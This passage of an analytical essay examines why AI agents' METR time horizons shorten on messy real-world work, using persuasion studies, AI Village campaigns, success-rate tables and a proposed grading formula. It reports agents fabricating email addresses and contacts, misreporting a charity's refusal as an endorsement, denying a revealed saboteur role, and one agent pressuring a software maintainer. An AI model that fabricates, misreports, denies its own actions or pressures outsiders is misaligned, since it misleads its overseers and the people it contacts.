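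Most of the effect also wore off. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 gift. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. They also note that the persuaders were strangers to the participants and that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

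### Colleagues played by language models

Most jobs depend on other people for more ordinary things, such as a file or a budget figure. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) introduced the simulated software company from which Pu and colleagues later took some of their tasks with missing instructions. Agents browse its internal websites, write code, run programs and message their coworkers. Language models play the coworkers, and a program awards partial credit at checkpoints within each task, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on the same simulation.

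The best agent in the original paper completed 30% of the tasks alone. Agents given full instructions later completed 66% in tests by Pu and colleagues and at most 29% in tests by Gulati and colleagues. These tests used different small selections of tasks, so neither figure shows how much agents have improved since the original paper.

The scores don't separate how well an agent deals with colleagues from how well it does the rest of the job. An agent may fail because it asked the wrong person or because it couldn't operate the project-management software. The simulated colleagues are also more forgiving than real ones. Each run can start from the same stored data, so they don't remember whether the agent misled or pestered them in an earlier run.

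### Weeks of work with the public

In the AI Village, agents deal with people who remember earlier interactions. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, has run the village since April 2025. Each agent has a computer, internet access, an email account and a group chat with the others, and together they pursue a public goal, usually for a week or more. The village began with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day by the time of Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account.

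The table shows some of the goals that depended most on other people. The running times come from AI Digest's timeline and may contain errors, because a language model wrote the timeline's summaries.

| Goal | Running time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity, April to May 2025 | 66 hours over 38 days | about $2,000 |
| Celebrate a story with 100 people in person, May to June 2025 | 48 hours over 33 days | 23 people came |
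| Run an experiment on human volunteers, September 2025 | 36 hours over 12 days | 39 participants of the 126 needed |
| Reduce global poverty, October 2025 | 46 hours over 12 days | a website that checks who qualifies for benefits, which no charity is known to have adopted |
| Get a park cleaned, February 2026 | 20 hours over 5 days | 13 volunteers signed up |
| Raise money for charity again, 2026 | similar to 2025 | $510 |

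The experiment on volunteers failed because the agents never built the different conditions they had meant to compare, a problem unrelated to recruitment. The park goal did lead to cleanups, which the organisers confirmed in a message published by AI Digest (2026). AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* also describes a volunteer who organised a group of her own.

Goals that lasted more than a month involved less than two weeks of full-time work. None of these accounts includes a human baseline, so it is unknown how long a person would have needed. The outcomes therefore can't be converted into a time horizon, and it is hard to say whether 23 guests is a good result for 48 hours of organising. Tekofsky describes the village's events as "existence proofs" of what agents can do, rather than controlled measurements, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*

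In the AI Village's early months, anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. Viewers helped a lot by getting agents unstuck, but they also sent them on detours and sometimes trolled them. AI Digest closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers now set the goal and typically send one to four more messages a week, during which the agents run for 20 hours.

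The agents in the 2026 charity drive were more capable than those in the 2025 drive and made several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but they raised about a quarter as much. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes this mainly to viewers, who gave most of the money in 2025 and were less interested the second time. They could no longer join the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer new. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The sum raised depends so much on other people that it is a poor measure of an agent's ability.

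### What agents did with a refusal

In late 2025, Claude agents in the village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists to promote the benefits website and a puzzle game. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that they had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and declined both times. (AI Digest's machine-written summary says that no charity responded, but Tekofsky examined the emails.)

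Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over the next emails until agents were telling other charities that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the rejection it received, and its notes contained both the refusal and the supposed endorsement. Sparse feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the agents had a plain answer and recorded it wrongly.

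The village's memory system probably made this worse. After about 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to keep and starts afresh with only its notes. Kozobarich observed that after several rounds of this, the notes still contain the agent's conclusions but not the doubts attached to them. The agents also keep long records that they seldom read.

Hearing back from only one charity may be normal when an unknown AI sends a few dozen emails. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* describes ColonistOne, an agent that sent 2,150 emails to researchers and journalists between June and September 2026, mostly to ask whether it had found a new result in their field. About 60 researchers replied (just under 3%), some of them angrily. At that rate, a few dozen emails would get one or two replies. A human stranger's emails might not do much better, but neither account makes that comparison.

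Other failures in the village had little to do with people. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in its online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for the park event, the other agents believed it and the group lost more than eight hours. Tekofsky found that models from late 2025 stayed on task much better than those from the spring, but often became less effective after doing the most obvious things.

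AI Digest has since required agents to submit each message to a stranger for approval, and the organisers approve it only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. Later outcomes in the village therefore partly reflect this rule and may understate how many people the agents could have reached without it.

Outside such projects, agents in 2026 also acted on other organisations' live systems. Tom's Guide's *I’m not trying to convince you of anything* mentions a case involving the company Hugging Face. One agent also tried to pressure the maintainer of a real software project, who refused. These cases show that agents in unscripted settings sometimes take steps against outsiders that no benchmark would have included. They don't show how often such steps work, because the public hears about the striking cases and nobody has counted the attempts that people ignored.

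### Regulators, courts and companies

No published study gives a time horizon for persuading a regulator, winning a court case or getting a company to change its plans. The persuasion experiments are a weak guide to such work, because institutions decide slowly, hear from both sides and rarely consider the same case twice.

Suppose an agent works for a residents' group that wants the city to lower a speed limit. It submits evidence in March, a committee discusses it in June and the council votes in October. Writing the submissions might take a person 30 hours, and METR's scale would count this as a 30-hour task because it measures working time, not waiting. A model with a 40-hour horizon may write each document well but still lose track of the case over the seven months. An agent in the village once stopped noting that it had a Twitter account and never posted there again.

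Good records could solve part of this problem, since an agent can look up in October what it wrote in March. It would still get very little feedback. The residents' group might get one or two replies in half a year, compared with six in a quarter of an hour in the persuasion experiments, and a polite reply from an official may give no clue to how the vote will go. If a conversation in March changed a councillor's mind, most of the effect could have worn off by October, judging by the experiments.

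Institutions also hear from opponents, but in the experiments nobody argued the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and that participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A motorists' association that opposes the lower speed limit has good reason to check the agent's claims and point out the false ones. A phone call to Heifer International would have exposed the village agents' endorsement as false. When opponents check claims, an agent that makes many quickly could do worse than a careful person who makes a few.

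The opposite could also happen, because written proceedings reward producing a lot of evidence fast, and a small organisation may not have the staff to check it all. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much money and time the other side has. If both sides use equally good models, neither benefits from the AI's lead over human debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

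Officials can adapt too, such as by limiting the length of submissions or refusing to read messages from agents. AI Digest's approval rule is a small example. An opponent might also try to influence the agent directly. In a game in the village where some agents were secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced its role in the chat and then denied having done so. Another agent presented the timestamped messages, but by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

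A low success rate is much more useful when an agent can try again. An agent that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success in five. A researcher at OpenAI can run such an agent several times and keep the best result. The residents' group has one chance to win the council's vote, and if it loses, the council may not reopen the question for years. A later attempt wouldn't be independent either, because the councillors would remember the first one.

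Even after the vote, it can be hard to say whether the agent succeeded. The council might lower the limit on only two of the ten streets, or it might have planned to do so anyway. Court cases have clearer results, but when one side must win, half of the parties lose however good their lawyers are. An agent that wins 50% of its cases could be as good as the average lawyer, whereas a 50% success rate on METR's suite marks the limit of the agent's horizon. METR also bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeeded, which would leave out losing lawyers even if they worked just as long and just as well.

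Comparing many similar cases with and without an agent would avoid these problems, but researchers would need about 390 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%. Hackenburg and colleagues could collect thousands of conversations in a few months because each took a quarter of an hour and participants were easy to recruit. A single regulator may not decide that many comparable cases in a decade, and by then the agents used in the first cases would be long out of date.

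## How much shorter horizons are on messy tasks

Success rates are available for several kinds of messy work, but not for work that aims to influence institutions. A dagger in the table marks each ratio calculated using METR's curve rather than taken from a publication. The two ratios without a dagger come from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Cells are empty where the data cannot support a figure.

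| Case and what it changes | Models and date | Success, clean to messy | Horizon shorter by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more point on METR's messiness score (any of 16 features) | Up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 50% to 42–46% | 1.2 to 1.5 times† | Compares different tasks, none of them very messy |
| File search with vaguer names (instructions) | o1, 2025 | 34% to 50% | about 5 times longer† | One task |
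| Ambiguous goal, context or constraints (instructions) | GPT-5.6 Sol and four others, 2026 | 77% to 25–34% | 9 to 14 times† | No human times for the vague versions |
| Removed details, MCP-Atlas (instructions) | GPT-5.2 and others, 2026 | 96% to 44% | | Counts the best of three runs |
| Maintainers judge small patches (scoring) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | 56% to 31% | 3.3 times† | One attempt, no review comments |
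| METR staff judge larger changes (scoring) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 27% to 0% | | 15 attempts, no successes |
| Designing evaluations (judgment, feedback) | Claude Opus 5.5 and others, 2026 | | | No success rate or human comparison |
| NanoGPT speedrun (cost of feedback) | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | | | No version with cheap feedback |
| Research work at OpenAI (several at once) | In-house agents, October 2026 | | 10 to 18 times at 50% success†, 33 times at 80% | No clean version, and its hours may be insiders' hours |
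| Research work at Google (several at once) | In-house agents, 2026 | | 41 times at 80% | One period only |
| Freelance projects (scoring, subject matter) | Fable 5, 2026 | 15.8% on messy | | Success does not fall with length |
| Running a shop (change, other people) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 5, 2025–2026 | | | Measured in money |
| One persuasive conversation (other people) | Claude Opus 4.6 and others, 2026 | | | All conversations are short |
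| Weeks of outreach to the public (other people, feedback) | AI Village agents, 2025–2026 | | | No human baseline |

Only the ratios for the file search, the ambiguous instructions and the maintainers' standards compare the same models on the same tasks. The ratio for ambiguous instructions falls from 9–14 to 4–6 if those instructions slow people down as much as the file search did.

A real request can be vague and also have its result judged strictly. If these two effects are independent, their factors multiply, and together they shorten the horizon by a factor of 13 to 20 (3.3 times 4 to 6). This is close to the factor of 10 to 18 implied by OpenAI's success rates, but the match means little. AM-Bench's instructions are vaguer than most people's, and multiplying the factors counts some failures twice because both AM-Bench and the maintainers penalise broken rules.

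### Errors in the human times

If both success rates come from the same tasks, an error in the human times mostly cancels out of the ratio. Such errors need not cancel in the figures for OpenAI and Google, because these divide a horizon based on METR's human times by one based on the company's own.

METR's measurements alone can have large errors. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler found in a late-November reanalysis that such intervals widen by another 14% when they allow for uncertainty in the human times. The systematic error considered in that reanalysis would put Naam's factor of 33 anywhere from 14 to 76, and counting failed human attempts would raise it to between 42 and 49. If OpenAI's hours are insiders' hours, the factor would instead fall to between 2 and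 7.

The ratio of 33 could be wrong by a factor of ten. Its effect on forecasts depends less on its exact value than on whether it stays the same as models improve.

### A constant factor and the delay it causes

Suppose messy conditions divide every model's horizon by the same number F. Horizons on messy work then double as fast as on tidy work, and older and newer models show the same ratio. With a doubling time D, messy work reaches any given length later by:

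delay = D × log₂ F

Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports, agents would be able to do a task on the job about 18 months after they can do a tidy task of the same length.

| Horizon shorter by | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 1.7 | 6 months | 12 months |
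| 10 times | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 18 times | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 24 months | 47 months |

The delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so a large error in the ratio has a much smaller effect on the delay. If the true ratio is 14 instead of 33, the delay is 14 months instead of 18, and if it is 76, the delay is 22 months. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10%, which changes the 18-month delay by less than two months.

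A real slowdown would matter more. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If that growth slowed and doubling times returned to seven months, the same 33-fold gap would take almost three years to close.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which compares nine benchmarks and Tesla's self-driving system, gives the best example of a constant factor. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics but doubled about as fast, and they were roughly two years behind. With a doubling time of four months, the formula gives nearly the same delay, 21 months for a factor of 40 and 27 months for a factor of 100.

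Messiness probably didn't cause that gap, however. The paper on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicks can't be the whole explanation either, since agents were about as far behind on the other benchmark, WebArena, where they can read a page's underlying text. The case shows that horizons can be much shorter in one field and still grow at the same rate as elsewhere, at least for a while. METR had few other fields with short horizons to study, so it couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stall.

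The similar growth on the two halves of METR's own suite also fits a constant factor, though only over a narrow range of messiness.

### Slower growth on messy work

If messy horizons take longer to double, the ratio grows with every new generation of models. With tidy and messy doubling times D₁ and D₂ and a ratio of F₀ today, the ratio after t months is:

log₂ F = log₂ F₀ + t (1/D₁ − 1/D₂)

Today's 33-fold gap would pass 100-fold after a year if tidy horizons double every 3.6 months and messy ones every 7.2 months. Messy horizons would reach today's tidy level after three years, when the gap would be about 1,000-fold. Naam concedes that a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings under exponential growth, so his case against fast forecasts depends mainly on the claim that messy horizons double more slowly.

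Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis gives a reason to take the claim seriously. In it, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify than programming and mathematics. If time horizons on messy work had kept doubling every seven months while those on tidy work came to double every 3.6 months, a ninefold gap would have opened in two years, on top of any earlier gap.

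If this explanation is right, the gap should be small for models from before the speedup and large for later ones. The maintainers' review supports this a little. The ratio between the two horizons was 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 5 and 20 for the four later models, though it was only 6 for the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ratios are unreliable because most of these horizons lie on the flat part of Fithian's fitted curve.

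Tesla's self-driving system had the slowest growth in METR's comparison. Its horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons on a mathematics contest doubled about every three. Driving was also the only field for which METR used data from real use instead of a benchmark, and it involves other people, constant change and mistakes that nobody can undo. These results are what one would expect if messiness slows growth. However, they cover only one company's product, METR had to use an entirely different method to measure it, and a car has to be far more reliable than a coding agent before anyone lets it work alone.

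Naam's evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly grew between June and October. METR explained in its January post how a fitted curve can produce this pattern. The curve has only two parameters, so when a model gets better at long tasks that it seldom completes, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall. OpenAI's agents improved in this way. At 50% success, where the estimate is more reliable, the fitted horizon grew between 2.6-fold and fourfold from March to October, depending on the slope. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given 3.8-fold growth, so the gap widened modestly or not at all.

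*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the tidy TH1.1 data. The curves match past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. OpenAI has published far fewer data points about real work, so slower growth on messy tasks is possible but not established.

### A ceiling on success

Shorter tasks are sometimes no easier for models. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when models could succeed half the time at hour-long software tasks. Emails take only a few minutes, and models write well. But a reply about a job depends on whether the person replying wants it and when they are free, and a follow-up on a project depends on what two people said in a meeting. A model without this information fails at a three-minute email just as it would at a three-hour report.

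A ceiling like this changes the shape of the curve. METR gives the horizon at any success rate p as

h_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is METR's own slope, about 0.87 when the base-2 slope is 0.6. If success can never exceed some rate c, however short the task, the 1 in the bracket becomes c:

h_p = h (c/p − 1)^(1/β)

At any success rate at or above c, the bracket is zero or negative and there is no horizon at all.

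| Highest possible success rate | 50% horizon shorter by | 80% horizon shorter by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | no 80% horizon |
| 60% | 6.4 times | no 80% horizon |

A modest ceiling on success rates therefore has little effect on the 50% horizon but can mean there is no 80% horizon at all. The gap between benchmarks and real work should then be wider at 80% success than at 50%. OpenAI's October figures show that pattern if each month gets its own slope, with a gap of 33 times at 80% and 18 times at 50%. With one slope for both months, the gaps are nearly equal, at 19 and 16 times.

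The experiments with unclear instructions are better evidence. In AM-Bench, ambiguity cut success by more than half even though no run lasted longer than five minutes. The two models that did best with full instructions did worst with reduced ones, so greater ability on tidy tasks didn't help them guess what the user had left out. A better model can overcome this kind of limit only by finding the missing fact or asking for it, as Pu and colleagues' agents did with some success.

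Success on freelance projects doesn't fall as projects get longer, but the best automation rate rose about sixfold in nine months, so whatever limits agents there eases as models and their tools improve. Human judges can also limit success rates for reasons unrelated to AI. Maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had already merged, so no patch author, human or AI, would have an 80% horizon by that standard.

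Epoch AI's essay also discusses reliability, which is easy to confuse with a ceiling on the success rate. Many jobs need a success rate of 95% or more, which an agent can reach only on much shorter tasks. Epoch AI estimated that going from 50% to 99% success shortens a horizon about a hundredfold, which reduced the one-hour horizons of early 2025 to under a minute. METR's formula with a base-2 slope of 0.6 gives a reduction of about two hundredfold. A 40-hour horizon would shrink to between 12 and 24 minutes, though both Epoch AI and the METR researchers it cites regard estimates at such extreme rates as unreliable. This reduction also applies to tidy tasks, and it becomes less restrictive as horizons grow, because doubling the tidy horizon also doubles the length of task that an agent can do 99% of the time. An agent with a ceiling of 80% cannot reach 99%, however much its horizon grows.

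The essay's remaining reason was that horizons depend heavily on the field. A similar analysis of chess would have given early 1990s computers horizons of hours or days, but nobody would have concluded that they could run an office.

For well-specified jobs with a strict judge, the best working assumption is that messiness shortens horizons by a constant factor, which fits both the similar growth on METR's two halves and OpenAI's growth at 50% success. For vague requests, a ceiling on success rates explains more, since agents fail at even very short tasks when they lack a fact they need. The possibility that horizons grow more slowly on messy tasks has the weakest direct evidence but would matter most if true.

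### Acquiring resources and influencing institutions

METR's suite is least informative about AIs' ability to gain money and power. People who buy and sell for a living deal daily with competitors, scarce resources and costly mistakes, but METR's tasks have no competitors and rarely involve the other two.

The evidence on acquiring resources indicates that horizons are shorter on paid work than on tidy tasks, probably by a factor of about ten, though anything from 3 to 40 is plausible. A model with a 40-hour horizon on tidy tasks would then have a 50% chance of completing a paid job of about four hours, or between one and 13 hours across the whole range. If the factor stayed at ten and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, agents would be able to do week-long paid jobs about a year after week-long tidy tasks.

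This estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's internal work, where the client is a colleague who can rephrase the request. Freelance results suggest that projects for strangers are harder. METR's curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 about a 50% chance of completing a project of the Remote Labor Index's median length, but it succeeded on 4.2% of the index's projects. Messiness is only one possible reason for the gap.

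The factor of ten applies to single jobs. It doesn't extend to running a business for a year, because Vending-Bench and Project Vend measured money, and an agent can make a profit through many small correct decisions without finishing one long task. Short horizons also limit an agent's income less than its ability to complete a single large venture. An agent that fails at five small jobs out of six can still be paid for the sixth, if each attempt costs little and clients keep offering it work.

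There is no defensible number for how much shorter horizons are on tasks that involve influencing institutions. In the persuasion experiments, models did better than people, but only in short conversations with willing listeners. The AI Village agents' false reports of a charity's refusal suggest that they would do worse on long campaigns than on tidy tasks of the same length, but this is only a guess about direction, based on uncontrolled projects. Estimating a ratio would require knowing how long comparable people take to win such cases and how often they do, and nobody has recorded either.

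## How to grade tasks for ambiguity, feedback and change

METR's messiness score can't show which features hurt agents' performance the most. A more useful scheme would grade a task separately for each kind of messiness and estimate how much each extra grade lowers performance. Some of the ideas this requires are decades older than language models.

### Simon on ill-structured problems

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked whether computer programs could solve problems that nobody had clearly defined. He thought it impossible to define a well-structured problem formally, so he listed requirements that a problem can meet to a greater or lesser extent:

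- There is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it may reach or consider on the way.
- It can represent every move from one state to the next.
- It can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
- If it acts on the outside world, its picture of what its actions do there is completely accurate.
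- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

METR's scoring programs meet the first requirement by design. Designing a house, one of Simon's examples, meets hardly any of the requirements at the start. The client tells the architect roughly what the family needs and can spend, and most other constraints come up only during the work. Choosing a heating system, for instance, raises the question of how cold the winters get. Each part of the design becomes a clear problem once the architect reaches it, but the job as a whole does not. A later decision can also undo an earlier one if the architect has forgotten why they made it. Agents that restart from their own notes, as in the AI Village, are probably even more prone to this.

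An easy way to measure how well a task is specified, based on Simon's requirements, is to give the instructions to five people who don't know the project and ask each to list what a finished result must have. The person who made the request then marks what they missed or got wrong. The more they missed, the higher the task's grade for ambiguity.

Simon also stressed that how well structured a problem is depends on the solver as well as the problem. A request that confuses a contractor may be clear to a maintainer, so graders need to judge every task with the same kind of person in mind. The natural choice is METR's baseliner, who has the professional skills but doesn't know the project.

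Herbert Simon suggested that all well-structured problems are ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. METR's staff do this formalising when they turn an idea for a task into exact instructions and a scoring program, and the human baseline leaves out the hours they spend on it. Whoever takes on a real request has to do much of that work themselves.

Simon expected that programs could handle ill-structured problems with existing kinds of mechanisms if they had better ways of bringing in relevant knowledge during the work. If he was right, vague instructions should hurt agents' performance less as agents get better at finding information. AM-Bench results so far suggest the opposite, since the strongest models handled reduced instructions worst.

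### Feedback that misleads

Quick feedback can still be useless. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease.

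Hogarth and his co-authors call a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the actions that caused it, and wicked if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. A grader who measured only delay might give the physician's feedback a good grade, so the scheme has to cover accuracy too. One way to measure accuracy is to collect the signals an agent can see halfway through a task, such as its own tests passing or a customer's thanks, and check how well they predict the final verdict. In METR's August 2025 experiment, an agent that could see the project's tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

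Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting where people learn something from the setting where they use it. Systematic differences between the two cause problems. A manager who sees only the performance of the applicants she hired, for example, can't learn how the rejected ones would have done. Random noise does less harm because more observations reduce its effect. Hogarth and colleagues wrote about people, but the distinction also applies to AI models that learn on tasks a program can score and then work for clients who judge by other standards.

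They also note that a changing environment can be kind if people can learn the pattern of change beforehand, as they can with the seasons. Monitoring training runs, the work OpenAI's agents do best, is similar. Feedback and change therefore need separate grades.

Graders could also record the size of the penalty for a mistake. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) called this exactingness in *Learning From Feedback* and varied it in five experiments in which people made the same kind of decision repeatedly. People did best when the penalties were moderate, and worse when they were very mild or very harsh. If agents behave similarly, a scale on which each step means a harder task would fit exactingness badly. It is safer to record exactingness separately than to mix it into the feedback grade.

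### Change and other people

The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the other two dimensions. They call an environment dynamic if it can change while the agent is deliberating. A crossword puzzle is static and driving a taxi is dynamic. Chess with a clock is in between, because the board stays the same while the player thinks but the clock keeps running.

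Under this definition, a fast agent faces less change than a slow one. An agent that writes a market report in an hour may finish before any prices move, while a person who takes a week has to revise it. A test that doesn't depend on speed is to make a plan on the first day, leave the environment alone for as long as a person would need to do the task, and then carry out the plan. If the plan still works, the task should get no points for change.

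Russell and Norvig count another person or program as an agent if its behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal whose achievement depends on what the first agent does. Chess players want each other to lose. Drivers all want to avoid collisions, but they also compete for parking spaces. A task's grade for involving other people could therefore reflect how far their interests conflict with the agent's, from a helpful colleague to an opponent.

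Their labels are mostly yes or no, and they admit that the answers depend on how someone defines the task. For example, they label medical diagnosis as single-agent, but add that a system might also have to deal with stubborn patients and sceptical staff. The labels help an engineer choose a program's design, but estimating how much harder each property makes a task requires data.

### Adding grades to METR's formula

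Suppose a task gets a grade mk on each dimension k, with 0 for the conditions of a tidy benchmark. METR's logistic formula can then take in the grades as an extra term:

logit(p) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t) − Σ γk mk

The cost γk is the amount by which one more grade on dimension k lowers the logit of the success rate, and Σ adds up the costs over all dimensions. For a task with only zeros, the formula is METR's own. The effective horizon is the task length at which success is 50%, so setting the left-hand side to zero gives:

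h_eff = h × 2^(−Σ γk mk / β)

With the slope of 0.6 used so far, a penalty of 0.6 halves the horizon for every grade. The maintainers' standards made horizons on small patches 3.3 times shorter, which corresponds to a total penalty of 1.04.

The human time t must be the time people need for the task as it stands, including any extra work caused by vague instructions or waiting for answers. Then γk measures only the harm that messy conditions do to agents beyond the harm they do to people. If researchers use the time for a tidy version, γk also includes how much the messy conditions slow people down.

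If the penalties for messiness stay the same as models improve, messy horizons remain a constant factor shorter than tidy ones, but if the penalties rise, messy horizons grow more slowly. For tidy horizons to double every 3.6 months and messy ones every 7.2, the total penalty must rise by about 1.0 a year. That is as large as the whole effect of the maintainers' standards, so researchers should be able to detect it by repeating the same tests for a year or two.

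The formula doesn't allow for a ceiling on success, which probably matters for vague requests. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours and a three-minute request whose vagueness costs 1.2. The formula predicts 99% success. If agents actually succeeded at 60% of such requests, the curve would need an upper limit c that depends on the grade for specification:

p = c / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the right-hand side of the extended formula. Researchers can only tell a ceiling from an ordinary cost by including some very short vague tasks, which existing suites mostly lack.

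### Estimating the costs

In principle, a single logistic regression can estimate all the penalties at once. Researchers would record the human time, the grades and the agents' results for many tasks, then find the values of h, β and γk that best fit the results.

Messy features tend to occur together. If every task got the same grade for slow feedback as for dependence on other people, penalties of 0.2 for slow feedback and 0.8 for dependence would fit the data exactly as well as 0.8 and 0.2, because only their sum affects the result. Running the agents more times would not separate the two penalties.

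The remedy is to build versions of one task that differ on a single dimension, as the experiments with reduced instructions did. If people need the same time for both versions, h and t cancel and the cost is:

γk = (logit(p_tidy) − logit(p_messy)) / (difference in grade)

Researchers could vary the other dimensions in the same way. To vary feedback, they could let the agent run a test program without limit in one version and only twice in another. To vary change, they could have another programmer edit the same files during the run in one version. To vary the role of other people, they could put a file the agent needs in its folder in one version and have the agent ask a colleague for it in another.

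Testing four dimensions separately takes five versions of each task, one tidy and one for each kind of messiness. These versions can't show whether the effects of the dimensions add together. An agent may cope with vague instructions when it gets quick feedback but fail when it doesn't, and finding this out takes six more versions, one for each pair of dimensions.

Measuring how much a change to a task lowers a model's success rate takes many runs. If success falls from 50% to 35%, estimating the change in the logit with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 210 independent attempts at each version. Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same task in METR's data are far from independent. If they were independent, a model would get the same result every time on about 60% of the tasks, but it did so on 83%. Ten attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at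 each of ten tasks.

This is a problem because METR's suite is small. In his January note for METR, Kwa wrote that there weren't enough tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Assuming all models share the same penalties reduces the number of parameters, but hides any rise in the penalties as models improve. A compromise is to let each penalty rise or fall steadily with a model's release date, which adds just one parameter per dimension.

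Grades are also only a ranking. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that most measures of ability put people or models in order without showing how far apart they are, and that choosing a logistic curve then sets the distances by assumption. Similarly, going from 0 to 1 on feedback may not hurt performance as much as going from 2 to 3. Fitting a separate penalty for each step would avoid assuming equal steps, but four dimensions with three steps each would take 12 parameters instead of four.

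The logistic curve is also a choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses a set of mathematical programming problems to compare it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. Under the exponential curve, an agent has a constant chance of going wrong for each hour the task takes a human, and messiness would raise that chance. With either curve, the fitted numbers describe one set of tasks and one group of human baseliners, so an effect of messiness measured on software tasks may not hold for running a shop.

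### How well human time measures difficulty

The formula uses human time to represent everything about a task that the grades leave out. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen tested this when they refitted METR's data. Their method estimates each task's difficulty for AI models from the pattern of successes and failures, then checks how closely that difficulty follows human time.

The fit is good across the whole suite, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The researchers then left whole families of similar tasks out of the fitting and predicted the results on them. Their curve predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures, though most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two fits are nearly the same, so METR's simple formula is a reasonable starting point for adding grades.

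The flat stretch is a reason to report performance losses in logits instead of as a ratio of horizons, because the ratio depends on whether the horizon falls within that stretch.

The grades also fit naturally into their model, which treats a task's difficulty as the value predicted by its human time plus a leftover part, some of which similar tasks share. If slow feedback makes tasks harder for agents, tasks with slow feedback should have larger leftovers. METR could check this now on the tasks it has already labelled for messiness, although hardly any of them involve a changing environment or other people.

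Human time may predict models' success less well on other kinds of tasks. METR found that it was a poor predictor on video-understanding tasks, and Fithian and Nguyen cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa mentions that OpenAI saw no link between the price of freelance software jobs and models' success at them, and doesn't know why. On such tasks, including those in the Remote Labor Index, β is close to zero and the effective horizon has no meaning, but the number of logits by which a grade lowers success is still meaningful.

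In their statistical study, Fithian and Nguyen assume, but do not establish, that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times mean the same thing for every task, though for 29% of the tasks the time is an expert's estimate. They also see no reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data, and most shops and permits take more work than that.

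### Four tasks on one scale

The scale below has four grades for each dimension. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Grade | Specification | Feedback | Change | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The instructions contain all that a newcomer needs | The agent can check its work within minutes, and the check matches the verdict | Only the agent changes anything | Nobody else's decisions matter |
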